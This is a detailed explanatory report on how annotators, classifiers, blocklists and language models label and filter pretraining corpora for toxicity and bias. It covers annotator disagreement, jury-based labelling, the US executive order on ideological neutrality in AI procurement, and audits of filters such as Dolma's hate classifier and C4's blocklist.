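Strict guidelines can greatly increase agreement among annotators. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, in which annotators are invited to give their own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, in which they are told to apply someone else's definition. To compare the two, they had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

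| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not help. People who received it seem to have relied on their own opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts as people who were asked for their opinions. A developer who gives annotators a one-paragraph definition of bias should probably expect the same result.

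Another advantage of detailed guidelines is that outsiders can read them and object. But somebody has to write them, and the annotators then reproduce that person's judgement very consistently. If the guidelines define criticism of a religion as prejudice against its followers, 20 annotators can agree almost perfectly and remove a large amount of ordinary atheist writing. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing them.

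Guidelines also have gaps, and annotators fill them with their own views. Röttger and colleagues mention that the guidelines for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021. Assuming 400 words a page, an annotator would need more than eight hours to read them once. A web corpus contains novels, sermons, court records and medical advice as well as social media posts, so its guidelines might have to be even longer.

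*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each text. If two annotators disagree, the developer can see whether they chose different guidelines or interpreted the same one differently. This makes it easier to check whether annotators are following the guidelines, but not whether the guidelines are fair.

### Balanced recruitment

To balance a panel, the developer has to decide whom it should represent. A panel with equal numbers of American liberals and conservatives may be reasonable for American news, but it isn't balanced for a corpus that also covers Nigeria and Brazil. The developer also has to choose which traits to balance, and beliefs seem to matter more than race.

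A representative panel must also be large. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of beliefs about one text takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds. The first study by Sap and colleagues had enough people, but they judged only 15 posts. Panels of this size are affordable only for small sets of documents. At 45 to 75 cents a label, having 100 people judge each document in a seed set of 5,000 would cost 225,000 to 375,000 dollars, while doing the same for the 3.15 billion web documents behind Olmo 3 would cost between 140 and 240 billion dollars.

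### Annotators from the affected community

People who belong to a group, or know it well, may understand texts that others misread. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, cite a project on gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities discussed drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. They also cite a study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech.

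Such annotators are few, so the majority in a general pool will usually outvote them. To benefit from what they know, a developer has to give their votes more weight or send them the relevant texts.

Their knowledge is a good reason to hire them, but the result may not be neutral in any of the senses above. Activists have opinions as well as expertise. Belonging to a group doesn't guarantee a different label either, as the ratings of African American English showed. It can also be unclear whose community a text affects. An article about transgender athletes in women's sport concerns both transgender people and female athletes, and a developer who consulted only one group would have taken a position.

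### Keeping every annotator's label

A majority vote hides how close each decision was. It can also produce inconsistent labels, because two panels may judge the same phrase differently. Davani and colleagues tried keeping all the labels instead of only the majority label. They used 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The researchers trained a classifier with a shared core and a separate output for each annotator. It predicts how all 18 would label a post, including the 15 or so who never saw it.

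One post in the dataset reads "Arise WHITE PEOPLE! We're back." Only one of its three annotators called it hateful, so its majority label was "not hate". The classifier predicted that 10 of the 18 annotators would have called it hateful. The prediction may be wrong, but it illustrates how a label can depend on which three people receive a post.

Davani and colleagues also took the majority of the 18 predictions and compared it with the majority of the real labels. The new classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels. The gain came from precision, which rose from 49.5% to 59.0%, while recall fell from 68.8% to 60.0%. A developer deleting text with the new classifier would lose fewer harmless posts but leave more hateful ones in the corpus. On a second dataset, which covered six emotions,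 the method did better on two and worse on four, though the ranges largely overlapped.

The classifier can also estimate how divided the annotators would be, which may be the more useful result. On a scale from 0 to 0.25, its predicted disagreement averaged 0.049 when its label matched the majority's and 0.170 when it didn't. A developer could delete the texts that nearly everyone would flag and send the divided ones to more readers. But keeping the labels doesn't settle the divided cases, and no method can recover the opinions of people who weren't among the 18.

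### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the developer choose whose opinions count. They trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, using 107,620 social media comments that five people each had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The 17,280 annotators had also given details such as their sex, race and politics. The developer specifies a jury, for instance six women and six men. The program then draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

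The jury model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The standard classifier was much less accurate for Black annotators (1.12) than for white ones (0.87), so anyone using it was already giving less weight to Black annotators' opinions, probably without knowing it. The jury model's average error was 0.65 for Black annotators and 0.60 for white ones.

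Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries of twelve. The original dataset's annotators were in effect a jury that was 74% white. In the 16 juries that the researchers could analyse, about three quarters of jurors were non-white, 2.9 times the share among the original annotators. Replacing the standard classifier with these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

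Most of the moderators wanted to include many groups equally, and many gave extra seats to groups that the comments targeted. They were not trying to match the population, in which white Americans are a majority. Other people might have chosen differently, since all 18 moderators were under 35 and 12 were white. The method makes the choice of jurors visible and easy to change, which is an improvement on a hidden choice, but it can't determine which jury is right.

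### How the same votes give different labels

Imagine 12 liberals, 12 moderates and 12 conservatives read two articles. Article A argues politely that immigrants ruin neighbourhoods. Article B argues that Republican voters are too ignorant to be trusted to vote. Nine liberals, five moderates and two conservatives flag A as biased. Three liberals, four moderates and eight conservatives flag B.

The table keeps these 36 votes fixed and changes only how much each group counts. The second row uses the political make-up of the first study by Sap and colleagues, treating everyone who was neither liberal nor conservative as a moderate. The third row swaps the shares of liberals and conservatives.

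| Liberal / moderate / conservative | Flag A | Flag B | Deleted if more than 50% flag it | Deleted if more than 40% flag it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 44% | 42% | Neither | Both |
| 59% / 12% / 29% | 54% | 38% | A | A |
| 29% / 12% / 59% | 37% | 51% | B | B |
| Moderates only | 42% | 33% | Neither | A |

With equal thirds, a ten-point change in the threshold can switch the result from keeping both articles to deleting both. The moderates look even-handed at 50%, but at 40% they delete only the article about immigrants. Every panel would delete both articles at 30% and keep both at 60%.

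Gordon and colleagues include a tool for finding the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. On a jury with four members from each group, replacing two of the twelve could be enough to delete article A under majority rule, and replacing three could be enough to delete B. A developer could use this number to find labels that depend heavily on who served on the jury, because replacing one or two people would change them.

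Another option is to delete a text only if most members of every group flag it. The number of seats each group has then no longer matters, and no side can by itself remove the other's writing. Both articles would stay in the corpus. That may be acceptable for political argument, but the rule also lets each group block the removal of prejudice that its own members don't recognise.

### Does high agreement show that a panel is neutral?

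Developers often report kappa as evidence that their labels are good, and it does show that annotators applied similar standards. Those standards can still be one-sided. Take 50 articles that attack the left and 50 equally harsh ones that attack the right. Suppose two left-leaning annotators each flag 90% of the attacks on the left and 10% of the attacks on the right, making their decisions independently. Their rate of agreement is:

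0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

Each annotator flags half the articles overall, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If an annotator who leans right to the same degree replaces one of them, the two agree on 18% of the articles and kappa falls to −0.64.

If the developer deletes whatever both annotators flag, the left-leaning pair will remove about 40 of the attacks on the left and almost none of the attacks on the right. The mixed pair will remove four or five of each. By the usual standard, the left-leaning pair looks well trained and the mixed pair looks hopeless, but only the mixed pair treats the two sides equally. Its labels are still poor, because they would leave most of the harsh articles in place.

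The kappa of 0.64 is close to the 0.65 to 0.68 that Banik and colleagues report. Agreement at that level can't rule out bias among their annotators, though it isn't evidence of bias either. The same is true of the 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues obtained with detailed guidelines, which they interpret as a sign that annotators applied one specified belief.

A direct test of neutrality would use pairs of texts that differ only in the party or group they criticise, with different annotators reading each version. A neutral panel should flag both versions equally often, and two left-leaning annotators would fail this test. Good pairs are hard to write because a true statement about one party's record often becomes false when the names change.

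### The US order on ideological neutrality

The American government has tried to require neutrality in the language models its agencies buy. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for these models, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and that developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. According to AGORA's summary, the order acknowledges technical limitations and allows exceptions for national security systems.

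The neutrality principle is about outputs and intentions, so a model that accidentally picks up a lean from its corpus would probably not breach it. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of "ideological dogmas". Many people on the left would reject that description, so both sides are unlikely to find the standard equally acceptable.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. The guidance took effect in March 2026 and, according to Digital Policy Alert, will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the office's director acts. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts.

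Agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, adopted a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final version mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the draft's ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend their use at any time. The clause is in force while the agency prepares a formal rule, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

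The Pentagon kept the original wording. In its 20 October memo, it calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory. Harper reports that the memo also gives purchasing staff template language they can adapt to each contract to enforce the two principles.

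## What happens when a few human labels train a filter for the whole corpus?

A panel can label thousands of documents, but a web corpus has billions, so developers often train a classifier on the labeled documents. The classifier scores every document in the corpus, and the developers remove those that score above a threshold.

In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe each step in building the corpus used to train the first OLMo model. To filter its web text for toxicity, they trained classifiers on comments that people had labelled for Jigsaw, the Google unit that also paid for the Civil Comments labels.

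### From labelled comments to a filtered corpus

The comments behind Dolma's filter come from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where editors argue about articles. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes an early project at the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw to label such comments. At least ten annotators judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment.

In a random sample of 37,611 comments, the annotators found attacks in only 0.9%, or about 340. A classifier needs more examples than that, so the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Of these, 16.9% were attacks, which raised the share in the combined set to 11.7%.

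The extra attacks also distort the classifier's scores. The seed set has one attack for every 7.5 harmless comments, while the random sample had one for every 110. If attacks look the same in both, a comment that the classifier gives a 50% chance of being an attack really has about a 6% chance. Developers can correct for this when they choose a threshold, but only if they know how rare attacks are in the text they want to filter.

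Wulczyn and colleagues got their best results by training on the share of annotators who labelled each comment an attack, rather than on the majority label. This helped even when the aim was to predict the majority label. The classifier was about as good as the combined judgement of three annotators, and the researchers used it to score 63 million comments, or 544 for every comment that people had labelled.

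For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues trained one classifier for hate and another for sexual content. Both used fastText, a fast and simple method that represents each word as a list of numbers and averages the lists for all the words in a text. In simplified form, the score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

where x is the average, and w and b are numbers learned from the labelled comments. Averaging discards most of the word order, so a sentence that quotes an insult will score much the same as one that makes it.

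Simple classifiers are popular because they take little compute to run. *Detoxifying the Commons* reports that a language model took 3.4 hours to label 100,000 texts for toxicity, while a small classifier took five minutes. At those speeds, labeling the 3.15 billion web documents behind Olmo 3 would take the language model 12 years and the classifier 109 days, though more machines would shorten both times.

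The last step is choosing a threshold, the toxicity score above which the filter removes a sentence. Soldaini and colleagues scored web pages sentence by sentence and compared thresholds of 0.4 and 0.0004. Most sentences scored close to 0 or 1, so the lower threshold would remove even slightly suspicious ones. It removed 29.1% to 34.9% of the text, compared with 5.5% to 7.3% for the higher one. Small test models did better on benchmarks with the lower threshold, but the team chose 0.4 because they needed two to three trillion tokens. The annotators who labelled the comments had no part in setting the threshold.

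### How common are filters like this?

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) examined 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight ways of keeping harmful text out of training data. The table shows how many models they list for each.

| Strategy | How it works | Models listed |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only trusted collections, such as Wikipedia | 7 |
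| Document seeding | Choose web pages by a rule, such as links that Reddit users voted for | 5 |
| Quality classifier | Keep pages that resemble trusted sources | 5 |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text that scores as toxic | 4 |
| Safety policy | Follow the developer's own policy | 4 |
| Word lists and other rules | Remove text that contains listed words | 3 |
| People in the loop | Involve people while building the dataset | 3 |
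| Blocked sites | Remove pages from listed websites | 1 |
| No strategy mentioned | | 10 |

The counts don't add up to 55 because some models use several strategies and the list groups related releases together.

Even the strategy that involves people doesn't necessarily require them to read the corpus. For BLOOM, a multilingual model, volunteers at hackathons chose which websites to crawl. For Google's LaMDA, crowdworkers helped create question-and-answer pairs labeled for harm.

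Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that developers now disclose less about their filters. Google published the scripts for building C4, so outside researchers could recreate the corpus with and without the blocklist and study what it had removed. But Google's report on the Gemma models mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers", and the reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 don't describe any filtering for harm. Without more detail, outsiders can't check whose labels trained a filter or what it removed. Their survey covers models released up to 2024, so it may not reflect current practice.

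Developers also reuse each other's labels. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a toxicity classifier trained on 320,000 examples from two Jigsaw collections to match Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer. Any bias in Jigsaw's labels could therefore affect several corpora.

### Why most flagged documents can be harmless

A filter can be right about 99% of harmless documents and still be wrong about most of the documents it flags. Suppose that 0.1% of documents are truly bad, and that a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are truly bad, is:

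(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 8.3%

In a corpus of a million documents, the filter flags 900 bad documents and 9,990 harmless ones. The table shows how precision changes with prevalence.

| Prevalence | Bad documents per million | Bad documents flagged | Harmless documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
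| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Testing the filter on the seed set would hide the problem, because bad examples are much more common there. In the seed set that Wulczyn and colleagues built, 11.7% of comments were attacks, so a filter with the same error rates would have a precision of 92%. To reach 50% precision where only 0.1% of documents are bad, the filter could flag no more than 0.09% of harmless documents. Raising the threshold would reduce false positives, but the filter would miss more bad documents.

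An audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, August 2026) found very low precision in the top score given by SafeLM, a classifier that rates harm from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). SafeLM was trained on a language model's labels instead of people's, but the same arithmetic applies. It gave a score of 5 to 1.0% of the documents it rated from Dolma 3. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-labeled 975 of those documents and rated 2.7% (about 26) severe and 61% benign. Typical false positives included source code, chemical safety sheets and records of who owns a web address.

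If those proportions hold for the whole corpus, SafeLM wrongly labeled just under 1% of all documents as severe. Although it was right about roughly 99% of the documents that weren't severe, nearly all the documents it labeled severe were false positives.

No person re-labelled the documents, so the 2.7% depends on one language model's severity ratings. Some of the other documents were less severely harmful, since 36% were rated between benign and severe. The 61% figure is better evidence of poor precision, because few people would see any harm in source code or a chemical safety sheet. The audit covered only documents with a score of 3 or more, so it can't show how much harmful text SafeLM missed.

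Minder and colleagues could tolerate low precision because their main method added short comments to flagged documents instead of deleting them. Low precision can matter more when a developer deletes flagged documents. Losing a random 1% of the harmless documents would hardly matter in a corpus of billions, but a filter tends to wrongly flag text that resembles what it was built to remove.

### What a blocklist removes

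A blocklist uses a handwritten list of words instead of seed labels, and it makes the same kind of mistake more crudely. C4's makers used a list originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. They removed every document that contained even one listed word, such as "sex".

For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, researchers grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups, and other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among the removed documents the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The last two percentages are rough because they come from just 50 documents.

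The researchers also estimated the dialect of each document with a program trained on tweets. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. Part of the gap arises because the list includes a word from the dialect itself, the form of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves. The program may also misjudge web pages because it was trained on tweets, for instance by treating explicit slang as a sign of African American English whoever wrote it. The gap is probably too large for such errors to explain all of it, and the researchers advise against using blocklists on web text at all.

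### How a lean in the seed labels spreads

A classifier can weigh a word against its surroundings, but it learns from the annotators' labels how much weight to give each word. Suppose the annotators label 45% of the seed comments containing the word "gay" as toxic, and the classifier finds nothing that distinguishes those comments from the harmless ones containing the word. It will give every comment containing the word a score of about 0.45. If the filter's threshold is 0.4, it will remove them all, even though the annotators considered most of the seed comments containing the word harmless.

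If the annotators had labelled 35% of these comments as toxic, the filter would have kept them all. Hiring different annotators could change the labels by ten points, which is enough to switch the filter between removing all of these comments and removing none. Real classifiers use many words at once, so the change is less abrupt.

The best-known example of this problem concerns African American English. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, summarise a 2019 study by Sap, Card and others, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. It found that the labels in widely used datasets linked the dialect with toxicity. Classifiers trained on these datasets strengthened the link, flagging text by Black authors more often than text by white authors. The study also found that annotators gave tweets in the dialect fewer toxic labels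 when the instructions identified the dialect.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether developers can remove the bias after annotation, using 86,000 tweets that people had labelled as toxic or not. They tried a training method meant to make the classifier rely less on dialect. They also tried training it on only the hardest third of the tweets, where simple cues such as swear words are less reliable.

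A third remedy changed the labels. The researchers had GPT-3 rewrite African American English tweets that were labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. They relabelled 954 of the 8,260 toxic-labelled tweets in the dialect this way. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% of them on average.

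| Classifier | Harmless dialect tweets flagged | Tweets by Black authors flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Changed training method | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Changed labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Changing the labels worked best, but the resulting classifier still flagged Black authors' tweets about 1.5 times as often as white authors', down from 1.7. Nobody had labelled the tweets in the last two columns for toxicity, so the comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often. The second column also uses test labels that may have the same bias as the training labels. Zhou and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and warn against using it in practice. They recommend recruiting annotators who speak the dialect, which a developer has to do before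 the labelling starts.

The classifiers also relied heavily on swearing. The original one flagged 65% of the harmless tweets that contained a swear word unrelated to any group. Every version did poorly on a separate set of insults with almost no swearing, such as a remark that French people smell. A filter like this would remove plenty of harmless swearing from a corpus and miss most prejudice expressed without swear words.

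### From short comments to web pages

A web page is usually much longer than a comment, which gives a filter more chances to make a mistake. Elazar and colleagues used a classifier trained on text from Wikipedia and Twitter to check each document's sentences separately, and counted the whole document as toxic if any sentence was. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless document of n sentences is:

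1 − 0.995ⁿ

This comes to 1% for a two-sentence comment and 22% for a page of 50 sentences. The real increase would be smaller, because errors tend to cluster on particular topics. Even so, this effect could explain part of the high toxicity that Elazar and colleagues found in some corpora.

C4's blocklist had a similar effect. Judging by the published sizes of the corpus with and without it, the blocklist removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the rest. A long document has more chances to contain a listed word, so the blocklist probably removed a disproportionate amount of long writing, whatever its subject.

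Dolma's filter avoids this problem by deleting individual sentences, but this can leave gaps in a text. For example, it might delete a politician's racist remark from a news report that still includes the apology.

Web pages also quote other people more than most comments do. Wulczyn and colleagues gave annotators a separate answer for comments that reported or quoted an attack, but did not use this distinction in the study. Ignoring it may have made little difference on Wikipedia's discussion pages, but on the web it would affect histories, court records and news reports, which often quote abuse to document it.

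Old books raise further problems. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes a toxicity filter for public-domain text, much of it from scanned historical documents. Its makers found existing filters "often infeasible or inappropriate" for this material. Scanning software misreads letters, and in books that use the long s, which looks like an f, it can turn "suck" into an obscenity. The team built a new training set, which a language model annotated for violence and four kinds of discrimination.

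### Whose mentions do filters remove?

To find out whom filters affect most, Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They looked up the people named in each sample in Wikidata, an online database, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. All five toxicity filters removed mentions of Western women at a higher rate than mentions of Western men. Dolma's hate classifier removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men, while C4's blocklist removed 4.2% and 2.3%, respectively.

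These differences barely change women's share of mentions in the corpus, which was 21.5% before filtering, 21.4% after Dolma's classifier and 21.2% after the blocklist. The effect was also uneven. Among Western women, the filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors.

The choice of filter mattered more. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared Dolma's classifier with profanity-check, a classifier used on The Pile, and found that profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's did. One of the five most frequent matches for HateBase, a list of hateful terms, was the phrase "married to".

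The other two filters selected for quality, and they let most toxic text through. One kept pages similar to ones that Reddit users had linked to. It removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that the toxicity filters had flagged, so the share of flagged sentences rose by about a quarter.

For a further audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with the filters. The researchers tested four filters: Dolma's classifier, C4's blocklist, HateBase and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers for harm while a chatbot is in use. From 102,727 Common Crawl documents, they collected 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, then compared how often each system flagged sentences about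 different groups.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

All four systems flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. By contrast, HateBase flagged mentions of transgender people (3.5%) less often than mentions of cisgender people (5.7%), and Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1% of the sentences about Central Americans.

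The percentages are high because every sentence had already triggered at least one filter. This also makes comparisons between groups hard to interpret. Suppose a blocklist flags 2% of all sentences about each of two groups. A second filter flags another 2% of the sentences about the first group, but only another 0.5% of those about the second. Among the flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate would be 50% for the first group and 80% for the second, although it flags sentences about both groups equally often.

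The finding about women is more secure, because the earlier study counted all mentions and found a result in the same direction. The findings about transgender people and Central Americans need a similar check. The 99.3% rate for Central Americans might mean only that many of the flagged sentences came from similar pornographic pages.

Stranisci and colleagues then had two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 sentences. The students decided whether they would remove each one, and could explain what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier was the only filter to flag a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it. One student wanted to keep the sentence because people with warts might need the information.

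The two students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. If they were equally strict, each marked about 17% of all the sentences for removal. They would have removed 11.5% of the text the filters flagged, which is no higher than that overall rate, so in this sample the filters' flags seem to have been a poor guide to what the students would remove. The comparison is rough because it depends on how the researchers combined the two students' answers.

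The students' reasons were sometimes hard to reconcile. They chose to remove one advertisement for sexual services because it objectified sex workers, and to keep another because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. The instructions probably encouraged them to keep text by having them consider the harm of removing it as well as the harm of keeping it. The students also saw only single sentences, and might have judged an advertisement differently if they had known the rest of the page was spam.

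Stranisci and colleagues deliberately oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. These are probably harder cases than the average flagged sentence, so the 88.5% doesn't measure how often the filters are wrong in general. The researchers call the exercise a "first-pass audit" and acknowledge that two annotators can't represent the range of views on harm. A random sample of 1,000 sentences flagged by one filter, each labeled by ten annotators, would give a better estimate. At 45 to 75 cents a label, it would cost $4,500 to $7,500.

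## Can language models do the annotating instead?

A language model can label the seed documents in place of people. Many developers now use a model for nearly all of the reading and have people write the guidelines and check a small sample of the labels.

Developers start by writing a prompt that defines the labels for a language model. They test the prompt on documents that people have already labelled and revise it until the model's labels mostly match the human ones. The model then labels hundreds of thousands of documents. Running it on billions would be slow, so the developers use its labels to train a small classifier that takes little compute, and use that to score the whole corpus.

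### How errors add up

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues built a filter called HarmFormer this way at Microsoft (*Towards Safer Pretraining*, 2025). They wanted to remove pages that promote harm but keep pages that only discuss it, such as advice on preventing suicide. They first used a deliberately broad prompt to narrow a million random web pages to about 50,000 that might be relevant. They then put together a test set of 491 pages, including some unrelated ones, and two in-house experts labelled them all. The experts' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

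The researchers revised a second prompt until GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the experts fairly well. Its precision on toxic pages was 0.87 and its recall was 0.79. GPT-4o then labelled 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Most were safe, so the researchers selected 258,000 with a more even mix of labels to train and test HarmFormer. HarmFormer's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85%.

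This 85% measures agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. HarmFormer misses some of the pages that GPT-4o flagged, and GPT-4o had already missed some that the experts flagged. Multiplying the two recalls gives a rough idea of how many toxic pages go undetected.

| Kind of harm | GPT-4o's recall against the experts | HarmFormer's recall against GPT-4o | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
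| Self-inflicted | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Illegal activity | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Ideological | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Hate and violence | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| All toxic pages | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The real figures could be somewhat higher, because HarmFormer may catch a few pages that GPT-4o missed. The two tests also used different pages. Even so, the filter seems weakest on the two categories closest to bias. Most of its false positives were pages that only reported a hateful statement or a violent incident, and GPT-4o also had trouble classifying such pages.

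In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to score 600,000 web pages from FineWeb for safety on a scale from 0 to 5, with a short reason for each score. They held back some of these scores as "ground truth" for testing two cheaper methods: a smaller language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, given the same prompt, and a classifier trained on the scores. Each document's final score was the higher of the two methods' scores.

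Taking the higher score catches more harmful text but also produces more false positives. If each method wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents, and their errors were independent, the combination would wrongly flag about 2%.

Maini and colleagues describe the classifier's 10,000 training examples as "GPT-4 labeled" in one place and "expert-annotated" in another, so it is hard to tell how much of the labelling people did. Human reviewers did help show that Meta's Llama models often gave a score of 4 or 5 to text that both the reviewers and GPT-4o-mini had scored 0.

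The Swiss team that built Apertus, an open multilingual model, filtered text for toxicity in nine languages. Much of the filter's training data came from historical texts that a language model had annotated, as described in *Toxicity of the Commons*. The team trained a classifier for each language and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores. A fixed share is simple to apply, but it doesn't depend on how common toxic text is. If 1% of documents in a language are toxic, at least four fifths of the documents removed will be harmless, and if 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic documents will remain.

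Volunteers had a smaller role in Apertus, labeling data used for tuning. The team used their 800 labels to choose a model and a prompt for identifying ideologically controversial questions. The chosen combination matched the volunteers' labels 73% of the time. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the questions, and pairs of volunteers agreed 66% of the time. The model then sorted several hundred thousand questions that no volunteer had checked.

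### The cost of a million labels

FineWeb's documents average about 700 tokens. Suppose the guidelines take another 800 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens in reply, enough for a label and a short reason. To label a million documents, the model would then read 1.5 billion tokens and write 100 million.

Prices vary widely between models and change often, so the table uses three assumed prices. The human cost is based on 45 to 75 cents a label, the range implied by OpenAI's contracts in Kenya. The last column covers the 3.15 billion web documents behind Olmo 3's final mixture.

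| Annotator | Price per million tokens read / written | A million documents | 3.15 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | $0.10 / $0.40 | $190 | $600,000 |
| Medium model | $0.30 / $2.50 | $700 | $2.2 million |
| Large model | $3 / $15 | $6,000 | $19 million |
| One person per document | – | $450,000 to $750,000 | $1.4 to $2.4 billion |
| Three people per document | – | $1.4 to $2.3 million | $4.3 to $7.1 billion |

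Labels from the medium model are 640 to 1,070 times cheaper than labels from one person. A model that reasons at length before answering costs more. If the large model wrote another 2,000 tokens per document, a million labels would cost about $36,000, still less than a tenth of what one person's labels would cost.

At these prices, checking the labels can cost more than producing them. Having three people read 2,000 of the million documents would cost $2,700 to $4,500, several times the cost of labeling all million with the medium model.

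A developer could even skip the small classifier and have a language model label the final corpus directly, which would avoid the second round of errors. But filtering starts with much more text. Labelling the 97 billion documents that Reflection had after removing exact copies would cost $68 million with the medium model, and the company would have to pay again after each change to the prompt.

### Labelling a few pages from each cluster

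Developers can also reduce the number of labels they need. *TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Google that groups similar documents and labels a sample from each group.

A program first turns each document, or each section of a long one, into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups the closest texts into small clusters and merges those into larger ones over several rounds, forming a tree with the whole corpus at the top and single texts at the bottom.

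Starting with the top-level clusters, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores up to 100 random texts from each cluster for quality. The program keeps the whole cluster if the average score is high enough and discards it if the average is low enough. Otherwise, the program samples each of the smaller clusters inside that cluster.

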